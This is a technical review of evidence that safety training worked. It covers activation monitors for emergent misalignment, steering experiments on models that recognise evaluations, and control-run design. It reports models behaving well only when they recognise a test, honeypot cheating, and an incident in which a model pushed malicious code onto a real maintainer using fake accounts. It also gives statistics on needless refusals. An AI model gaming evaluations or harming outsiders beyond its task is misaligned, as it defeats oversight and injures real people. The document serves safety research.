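When researchers compare models, a feature can help predict a behaviour because both have the same origin. Li and colleagues give an example from genetics, where studies have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers. Although hair doesn't affect the painkiller, its colour helps predict the response because the two are linked by inheritance. Similarly, learning the nested rule may produce sign-matching heads as a side effect. Researchers could then use the heads to tell what the model has learned, even though the heads hinder the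 model.

Neither result fully establishes its general conclusion. Li and colleagues' sign-matching heads affect behaviour, though in the unexpected direction, so they are not an example of a predictor with no causal role. The question-formation heads are a better example, although backup circuits could have hidden their effect. A causal role also isn't sufficient for good prediction. In Huang and colleagues' own data, some early-layer representations had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether or not it answers correctly.

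A feature that only correlates with a behaviour may stop predicting it once training changes the feature itself. Suppose a developer learned that nested-rule models have sign-matching heads and trained a new model to have them. The model might develop the heads without the rule, and the training could even weaken the rule. Safety methods that train on a distance between activations carry the same risk. A correlational predictor is more trustworthy when nobody has optimised for it and the new models were trained much like the old ones.

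A direction that predicts behaviour can still be hard to use for control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed a model away from a misaligned persona's direction during fine-tuning. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 51%, whereas a random push of the same size lowered them. But removing the direction from the activations reduced misalignment. The paper explains that removal sets the model's position along the direction to zero, while a steady push can drive it far past zero, to values the model may never have produced before.

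### Predicting emergent misalignment

The same persona directions are at the centre of the most relevant predictions for safety. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Each is the difference-in-means direction between replies that show a character trait, such as "evil", and replies that don't. The movement of a model along the vector $v$ during fine-tuning is then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{(\bar{a}_{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_{\text{before}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

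According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between this shift and how much the fine-tuned model expressed the trait. They also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. That would be a real forecast, because the fine-tuned model would not exist yet. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that the vectors can identify data that will bring out a persona, and that they do so more accurately when combined with information from the model's gradients.

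#### Seven traits instead of one

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction on a much larger scale. They wanted to detect emergent misalignment without generating and grading answers throughout training.

They first took the model before fine-tuning and found a direction in its activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. Each direction is the difference between the average activations under system prompts that encourage the trait and under prompts that discourage it. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction.

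To link those numbers to behaviour, they fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets and had GPT-4o grade each checkpoint's answers to 72 open-ended questions. For each model, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the share was above 6%.

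The main test used three fine-tuning datasets that the predictors had not been fitted on. It covered 36 training runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues also rebuilt Chen and colleagues' "evil" vector and tested it on the same checkpoints.

| What the predictor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
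| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| First seven principal components | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Total size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but raised many false alarms. Replacing its linear predictor with a random forest cut false alarms to 8.4%, but it then missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints. The seven traits' false alarm rate also depended on the predictor. It was 2.0% with a random forest and 11.6% with gradient-boosted trees, a similar method, and the calibration data had given no clear reason to prefer the random forest.

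The choice of directions mattered more. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with unrelated concepts such as humour and formality, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With random directions, it missed 43.9%. The success therefore didn't come just from having seven measurements. The seven traits may not all have been needed, though, since the honesty direction alone missed only 2.8%.

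#### Harmless training also moves the activations

In a further experiment, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same questions about extreme sports, once with reckless replies and once with safety-conscious ones. Between 7.4% and 26.4% of the models' answers were misaligned after training on the reckless replies, compared with at most 0.5% after training on the safety-conscious ones.

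Harmless fine-tuning moved the activations 72% as far along the seven directions as harmful fine-tuning did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. A plot of the harmless run could easily have looked like evidence of a dangerous change. The two were much easier to tell apart using all seven numbers. The predictors, which the team had not refitted, gave false alarms on 0.9% of checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones, including four of Qwen's eight.

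#### Where the predictions fail

The monitor mostly detects misalignment as it happens. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged 16 at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test, 4 earlier and 4 later. Its main advantage over the behavioural test is that it takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to write answers for another model to grade.

The two dangerous held-out datasets were also somewhat similar to the fitting data, which included a dataset of bad medical advice. One contained risky financial advice, and the other contained subtle misinformation, some of it on medical topics. When Nghiem and colleagues fitted the predictors without the medical advice and then tested them on it, the predictors missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

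The lack of dangerous examples probably explains much of this. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a misalignment rate higher than the highest in that data. In another test, the team left out all the harmful-advice datasets but added the reckless sports replies, and the predictors missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints from harmful advice. When the team removed the sports data as well, no dangerous examples remained for Qwen and Gemma, and the overall share missed rose to 68.0%. The predictors could recognise danger from a different subject, but only when their training data included enough dangerous examples.

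Nghiem and colleagues got mixed results when they applied predictors fitted on the smaller models to two models with 14 billion parameters. For Phi-4, the predictors missed no dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 7.4% of the safe ones. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint and a linear predictor missed 34.5%. Refitting the random forest on that model's own training runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. The monitor also never raised an alarm when fine-tuning began from a model that was already misaligned, and recalibration did not make it reliable. This failure is more worrying for anyone who monitors a model with an unknown history.

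### What one before-and-after comparison can't provide

Suppose a team plots a model's activations before and after safety training, and the trained model resists a new jailbreak better than the original. Training will have changed thousands of measurable things, including the average length of activations, the angle between the harmful and benign groups, and the attention patterns of many heads. With only two models, every measurement that changed perfectly separates the safer model from the less safe one, so the team cannot tell which measurements would predict a third model's behaviour.

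Li and colleagues could test whether attention patterns predicted which rule a model followed because their models used different rules despite scoring almost identically on familiar data. If all 270 models had followed the nested rule, there would have been no differences to predict. A study of a safety method needs the same kind of variety, including training runs in which the method failed on unfamiliar prompts. The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary when training is repeated.

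A study must also measure the outcome separately, on the inputs that the claim is about. The plots for ARCF, which trains on misleading conversation histories, don't include such inputs. Even a direct behavioural measurement can miss the relevant cases. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), whose models were misaligned only when certain keywords or contexts appeared. After some common remedies, general tests no longer detected the misalignment, but it remained on prompts that resembled the training data. If Nghiem and colleagues' 72 questions had missed a problem like this, their predictors would have learned to classify the affected checkpoints as safe.

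Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability can serve as a form of evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In one of their examples, a refusal feature that researchers had found using activations from chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. A held-out test can expose such a failure only if the held-out data includes the kind of input on which the claim fails.

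Li and colleagues held out models. The unfamiliar strings were new to the models, but the researchers had used other models' answers to those strings when they fitted the attention statistics. Huang and colleagues fitted their methods only on familiar prompts and then changed the prompts, which is closer to predicting the effect of an unknown attack, but they mostly tested one model. Nghiem and colleagues held out fine-tuning datasets but kept the same models and 72 questions.

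Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built an early benchmark covering many changes of this kind. On its 15 hardest shifts, methods that used a model's internal representations beat ordinary fine-tuning on average but were close to chance or worse on six.

Zhou and colleagues could test their ARCF plots in a similar way. They would train many models with different versions of the method and measure how well each one separates harmful from benign activations on familiar prompts. Then they would check whether the models with better separation also resist H-CoT, one of the unseen attacks. To estimate how well separation predicts resistance to a new attack, they would leave out each attack family in turn, fit the predictor on the others, and test it on the one left out.

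## Whether good behaviour depends on the model recognising a test

Researchers can leave out one attack family at a time because they have examples of every family. Developers care most about the change from evaluations to real use, and they can't test it this way because anything they set up in advance is an evaluation. Recent models can often tell evaluations from real use, and some write in their chain of thought that they suspect a test. A model that behaves well in every evaluation after safety training may behave well generally, or may do so only when the input looks like a test.

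### Why clean results may not separate the two explanations

If the training scenarios look contrived, "avoid harm" and "avoid harm when the scenario looks contrived" fit them equally well, just as two different rules fitted the bracket strings. Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of its test runs as tests. It misbehaves at a rate $m_1$ in those runs and at a rate $m_0$ in the others. The tester sees only the mixture:

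$$M = q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0$$

A model might never misbehave when it recognises a test, but misbehave 20% of the time when it doesn't ($m_0$ = 20%). If it recognises 95% of test runs and mistakes 5% of real use for a test, testers will see it misbehave 1% of the time and users will see 19%. If it recognises every test, the results contain no information about $m_0$.

Reading the chain of thought helps only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime, because Haiku had often said that it recognised the scenarios. They were all variants of three stories, so Anthropic expected that Haiku also recognised them when it said nothing.

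Internal evidence offers a way to test the explanations. Researchers find a direction in the activations that tracks test recognition, suppress it by steering, and run the same tests again. If the share of recognised runs falls from $q$ to $q'$ and nothing else changes, the rate of misbehaviour changes by

$$M' - M = (q - q')(m_0 - m_1)$$

The rate stays the same if the model behaves well generally, since $m_0$ then equals $m_1$, and rises if the model behaves well only in tests it recognises. An unchanged rate is evidence of general good behaviour only if recognition actually fell, because the model may have stopped writing about tests while still representing them at another layer.

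### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an early use of this method on a commercial model before release. The company's interpretability team suppressed representations of test recognition in honeypots (scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave) and in longer conversations run by an automated auditor.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. These features also activated on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but subtracting a test-recognition vector brought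 it back to roughly 8%.

If the steering changed only recognition, 8% is probably an underestimate of how the model would behave when it suspects nothing. With $m_1 = 0$, the formula for the mixture gives

$$m_0 = \frac{0.08}{1-q'}$$

Complete suppression would make $m_0$ 8%, but if the model still recognised half the tests, $m_0$ would be 16%.

The steering may have changed more than the model's recognition of tests, though. An assistant reading a real inbox also needs to notice fake or suspicious content, because some of the emails will be scams. Weakening the feature for such content could make the model less careful for reasons unrelated to tests. The rise from 0% to 8% is therefore good evidence that something the team suppressed was helping the model behave well, but weaker evidence that it was the model's recognition of being tested.

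There is also evidence that Sonnet 4.5 improved generally. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that the model did better even in parts of the evaluation where an identical situation could easily arise in real use, so it couldn't know it was being tested. Single harmful requests are probably the clearest example, since a tester and a malicious user can send the same sentence. On those, the share of harmless responses rose from 98.22% for Sonnet 4 to 99.29% for Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, was more cautious about deception, saying that the low rates might be "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Both findings could be true, because training could have made the model safer on plain requests and also better at recognising elaborate tests.

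### A model with a known answer

The true value of $m_0$ for Sonnet 4.5 is unknown, so nobody can check whether suppression gave the right answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a model whose true $m_0$ they knew.

Researchers chose a harmless behaviour to study, writing type hints in Python code (notes that state what kind of data a variable holds). They first continued a model's pretraining on documents saying that the model uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always means it is being tested. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings. The finished model wrote them more often in evaluations than in deployment, so its behaviour depended on recognising a test.

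Steering against test recognition made the model act as if it were deployed, even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues computed the steering vector from the original model, before the extra training, and it still worked after that training had linked a new behaviour to it. This matters because a developer wouldn't have a version of the model with the hidden behaviour labelled.

This is the best evidence that suppression can expose test-dependent behaviour, but the team planted both the behaviour and its link to recognising a test. A dependence that arises over a long training run may be spread across more directions or mixed with ordinary caution. The result also doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms. To estimate that, researchers would need to steer models known to behave the same way everywhere and count how often their behaviour appears to get worse.

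### Whether steering itself causes the misbehaviour

The main worry is false alarms. Steering can push activations to values that no real input produces, which might make a model misbehave even if its safety training generalised perfectly. Researchers usually check for this by adding random vectors of the same length. If the model still behaves well with those vectors and misbehaves only when researchers suppress test recognition, general disruption from steering is an unlikely explanation.

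The reply is sound, but it covers less than it appears to. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. For $d$ dimensions, the average size of the cosine between them is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random push moves the activation along any particular meaningful direction only about 1% as far as a push of the same size straight along it. Steering with random vectors can therefore show whether the model withstands a disturbance of the same overall size. But random vectors barely move the activation along the directions for suspicion, harm or caution, so they can't show whether the test-recognition vector affected one of those by accident. Steering along other meaningful directions, such as formality or doubt about a sender's honesty, would be a harder comparison.

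Comparing against random vectors also doesn't reveal whether steering has gone too far along the right direction. In the earlier persona experiment, where steering away from misalignment increased it, a random push didn't have that effect, so the comparison would have ruled out general damage without correcting the wrong conclusion. It helps to check whether steering keeps the model within its normal range. Suppose real conversations average 2 along the test-recognition direction and tests average 6. Subtracting 4 moves an average test to the real-conversation average, but subtracting 10 moves it to −4, which may be a state the model has never been in.

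Another useful control is to apply the same steering to inputs from real use. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that the model rarely mistakes real use for a test.

| Change to the activations | Model behaves well generally | Model behaves well only in recognised tests | Steering damages the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress recognition during a test | No change | More misbehaviour | More misbehaviour |
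| Random push of equal size during a test | No change | No change | More misbehaviour |
| Suppress recognition during real use | No change | Little change | More misbehaviour |

The test in the last row can reveal side effects that tests with random vectors miss. If suppressing the direction also makes the model careless with real emails, the direction probably represents something besides test recognition. Developers would have to run this test on recorded or copied conversations, with no actions taking effect, and those conversations would need to contain enough opportunities to misbehave to measure how often the model does.

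### The system cards of 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was routinely checking whether its models recognised tests without saying so. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes how the company examined activations for this unspoken awareness and studied the effect of suppressing them. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

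Anthropic reported in its June card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage, but that this awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects." The first finding makes the suppression test more important, because a model can't base its behaviour on a difference it doesn't represent. The second is reassuring, but the formula shows that a small effect may also mean the suppression was incomplete.

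Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their card reports how often recognising a test seemed to influence the model's choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the recognition to a concrete choice or action. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

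These shares are large, but they don't measure how recognition affects the model's behaviour, which is what a reader most needs to know. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. A score of 6 means a judge thought recognition shaped a choice, but it doesn't show what the model would have done otherwise. Recognition might have turned a harmful action into a harmless one, or only changed the wording of a refusal.

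Comparing misbehaviour in high-scoring and low-scoring transcripts would be only a start, because the scenarios also differ. An elaborate trap is both easier to recognise and more tempting, so transcripts with more recognition could also show more misbehaviour, even if recognition prevented some. Rerunning the same scenarios with recognition suppressed avoids this problem and would turn the 43% into an estimate of how far to discount the audit.

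A small behavioural experiment suggests that the effect is no longer modest in every model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) gave models a honeypot task on which they could cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that its near-perfect record on most of the honeypots overstated its honesty.

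### Newer Claude models in the UK institute's tests

The hardest case to interpret is an accident from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

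In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its chain of thought when it held back.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
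|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

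Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the more recent Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore write that they "cannot confidently attribute the decrease" between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated caused the decrease.

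Suppose that Mythos 5.1 attacks as often as Mythos 5 when it doesn't recognise a test, and never attacks when it does. To bring the attack rate down from 60% to 0.3%, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the runs that would otherwise have ended in an attack. If recognition were unrelated to whether a run would otherwise have ended in an attack, it would have to recognise 99.5% of all runs. If it recognised only 90%, the observed 0.3% would imply an attack rate of about 3% in the remaining runs, a twentieth of Mythos 5's. The 0.3% is imprecise because it comes from a single attack in 300 runs, but even its 95% upper limit of 1.6% would imply a rate of only 16% in the remaining runs.

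This counts in favour of real improvement, though not decisively. The chance to attack a stranger's project may be what makes a scenario look like a test. In that case, the model could recognise only about 60% of all runs as tests and still avoid nearly every attack. It could also recognise some tests without saying so. The institute relied on chains of thought and the models' answers to questions, so it couldn't measure how often this happened. Steering Mythos 5.1 to suppress test recognition and rerunning the 100 scenarios would be much more informative, especially if the same steering were applied to Mythos 5, which has little test recognition to suppress.

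A model's stated reasons don't settle the question either. A generally safe model would say that the attack was out of scope, but so might one that held back only because it recognised a test. A model's answers under questioning can also be a poor guide to what it does during a task. In a reconstruction of the original incident, the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When asked directly, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would harm someone, but it still continued the attack in every run. With a further section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

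### Different beliefs about the test

The UK incident also complicates the idea that a single direction represents test recognition. Mythos 5 recognised that it was in a hacking exercise but often wrongly concluded that the maintainer was simulated, which made the attack seem acceptable. A model may behave worse if it believes the situation isn't real, but better if it believes its behaviour is being checked. A steering vector made from the difference between tests and real conversations could contain both beliefs. The effects of suppressing them could then cancel out, and the lack of change would look like general good behaviour.

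In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found direct evidence that a model's belief about a test's purpose affects its behaviour. All six models did worse on safety evaluations than on comparable decisions in production, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved well because they recognised a test. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective improved its performance substantially, and telling it an incorrect one made its performance substantially worse.

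This may explain why one line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since the line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hinted at the objective. Interpretability researchers should therefore look for separate directions for "this is simulated", "this is an evaluation" and "this evaluation measures whether I behave well", and report the effect of suppressing each.

Evaluators can also reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, and the models couldn't reliably tell test transcripts from real deployment data. A model that can't tell a test from real use can't reserve its good behaviour for tests, so realism is a more direct remedy than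 steering where evaluators can achieve it. However, rare and extreme situations are hard to stage convincingly. In later tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage but couldn't rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed the models' behaviour.

### How much confidence the evidence has supported

Anthropic's confidence fell during 2026, which it attributed to events outside its planned tests. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It kept the low rating for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

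## Control runs and study design

Suppose a safety-trained model behaves well on unfamiliar inputs, even when nothing suggests a test, and its activations have changed as the team expected. The safety content of the training may still have had little to do with either result. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations whatever the data are about, and safety data usually have a narrow subject, a fixed format and many similar replies. The fifth step of the inference is to separate these effects from the effect of the safety content, which requires a second training run identical except for the content.

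### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with the original models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had become misaligned after training on harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one, trained on lists of numbers, had acquired a preference for cats.

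The team ran each pair of models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\Big]$$

This average revealed the subject of the training. It would have been close to zero if training on cake recipes affected only how a model processes text about cakes. The team translated each difference into words by inserting it into a prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted. At the most revealing position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. When the team added the difference to the activations while the model answered ordinary prompts, the answers also reflected the subject. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista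 and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model's answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's value. This made predictions of the fine-tuning data worse and, in two of three models, improved predictions of unrelated text.

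A safety dataset in which every prompt is harmful and every reply is a refusal is narrow in the same way. Training on it could leave a constant trace of the topic of harm in the model's activations, even when the input is a recipe. A plot would then show that the activations had shifted, even if the model had become no better at recognising harmful requests.

The format of training documents can also leave a trace in a model. *Diff Mining* (2026) examines changes in the output probabilities of a model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes and Python code comments. One group of words identified by the analysis consisted almost entirely of words in capitals from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

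The traces weaken as the data become more varied. Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data reduced them substantially, and when there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, the agents could no longer reliably name the subject. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace when they compared base models with their chat versions.

Broad fine-tuning still changes activations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that a dictionary of features learned from a base model described the chat model's activations about as well as the base model's, but the features activated on different inputs. Some now responded to harmful instructions, and causal tests confirmed that these features influenced refusal. Chopra's run on logical inference showed that training without safety content can change feature values more than safety training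 does. Evidence that safety training changed the activations is therefore weak until researchers know how much other training would have changed them.

### Repetitive refusals

Safety replies tend to repeat a few phrases, and this might affect activations separately from their subject. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured the variety of replies by their entropy, where $p(w)$ is the share of all tokens that are $w$:

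$$H_1 = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

Replies in a general dataset had an entropy of 12.05, which is the entropy of an even choice among about 4,200 tokens. Replies in the safety dataset WildJailbreak had an entropy of 9.18, or an even choice among about 580. Two other safety datasets fell between them, at 10.05 and 11.11.

The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in separate runs of 100,000 examples, each with a different share of safety data. They report that a larger share concentrated the variance of the activations on a few principal components. They also computed an alignment score, the cosine between each model's third principal component and that of the model trained without safety data.

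| Share of safety data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Benign prompts refused | 63% | 74% | 79% | 84% | 82% | 85% | 97% |

The values in the two rows clearly change together, but the score measures how far one component has rotated, not how concentrated the variance is. The refusal figures are also odd because a model trained without safety data refused 63% of benign prompts.

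Liu and colleagues argue that repetition causes the geometric change, which then causes the needless refusals. Their remedy, an extra term in the training loss, makes this harder to believe. The abstract describes the term as penalising concentrated variance, but the formula is

$$\text{extra loss} = -\,\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

with $\lambda_j$ as the variance along component $j$. Training makes a loss smaller, so this term rewards concentration on the first $k$ components, as the section that introduces it also says. With the term added, the score on a test of needless refusals improved from 0.51 to 0.86. If the formula is correct as printed, more concentration went with fewer needless refusals, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

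The design also doesn't separate several possible causes. As the share of safety data rose, the training data contained more refusals, more text about harm, more repetition and fewer ordinary questions with helpful answers. The last of these could explain the needless refusals even if geometry played no role. To isolate repetition, the team could have trained another model on harmless questions with helpful but equally formulaic replies. If variance became just as concentrated in that model, repetition, rather than safety content, would be the likely cause.

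### Similar directions and different robustness

The training objective affects the result even when two teams both use safety data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used each of three objectives to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates example replies. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT) imitates replies that first reason about whether the request is safe. ORPO trains on pairs of better and worse replies.

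They computed each model's refusal direction by difference in means. In all three architectures, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction. One might therefore expect SFT and ORPO models to resist jailbreaks about equally well. The table shows how often jailbreaks from WildJailbreak succeeded.

| Model | Before training | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
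|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

SFT and Ra-SFT gave similar results, and ORPO did much better than either. On a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, Ra-SFT and ORPO had the most similar results in every model. The two objectives with the most similar directions did not produce the most similar behaviour on either benchmark.

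The study can't fully separate the effects of the objective from those of the data, because ORPO needs paired replies and used 11,179 prompts, while the other two objectives used 20,000. Ra-SFT replies also begin with reasoning, so its unusual direction may partly reflect how a reply opens. Nguyen and colleagues used the same seed throughout, and when they evaluated one Gemma model twice, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched between refusal and compliance. A control run on only the benign data would have shown how far each direction moves without safety examples.

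### A matched control run

A control run starts from the same model as the safety training and matches it in prompts, length, format and number of steps, but leaves out the safety content. In an invented example, a score for how well activations separate harmful from benign prompts rises from 0.10 to 0.60 after safety training. After the control run, it rises from 0.10 to 0.45. The total rise then divides into two parts:

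$$\underbrace{0.60 - 0.10}_{0.50} = \underbrace{(0.45 - 0.10)}_{0.35\ \text{from fine-tuning in general}} + \underbrace{(0.60 - 0.45)}_{0.15\ \text{from the safety content}}$$

The before-and-after comparison alone would make the effect of the safety content look more than three times as large as it is. These proportions are realistic, given how far harmless training moved the activations in Nghiem and colleagues' experiment with sports questions.

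Deciding what counts as safety content is the hard part of designing a control run. A team could pair the harmful prompts from safety training with a neutral task, such as naming the grammatical subject of each request, and match the replies in length. This control exposes the model to just as much harmful text but never teaches it to refuse. If the team suspects that stock phrases explain the change, it could instead train a model to give stock refusals to an arbitrary half of harmless questions. Any remaining difference between this model and the safety-trained one would then come from connecting refusal with harm. No single control run rules out every alternative explanation, so the team should choose a control that tests the most plausible one.

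Sometimes a suitable model already exists. The ARCF team could have added its GRPO-only models to the activation plots without further training. Researchers can also borrow fine-tuned models from other projects. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) does something similar for models that process images and text. It measures the activation trace of fine-tuning on one domain, subtracts that trace while the model runs, and compares the effect with subtracting the average trace of the other domains, scaled to the same size. This is a stricter test than subtracting a random direction, because the other traces also come from real training.

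The team needs to measure both behaviour and activations after the control run. In the earlier example of the cautious opening line, comparing activations alone would have shown that the geometry was not specific to safety training, but it would not have shown that the opening line caused the improvement.

### Why the training run is the unit of evidence

The difference of 0.15 comes from one pair of runs, and another pair might give a different result. Fine-tuning is partly random, most obviously in the order of the examples, which depends on the random seed. If the score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.07, and 0.15 is only about twice that. With five runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference in mean scores falls to 0.03.

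More test prompts don't reduce this uncertainty. Suppose researchers train $R$ models with the same method and test each on $n$ fresh prompts. The standard error of the average refusal rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{Rn}}$$

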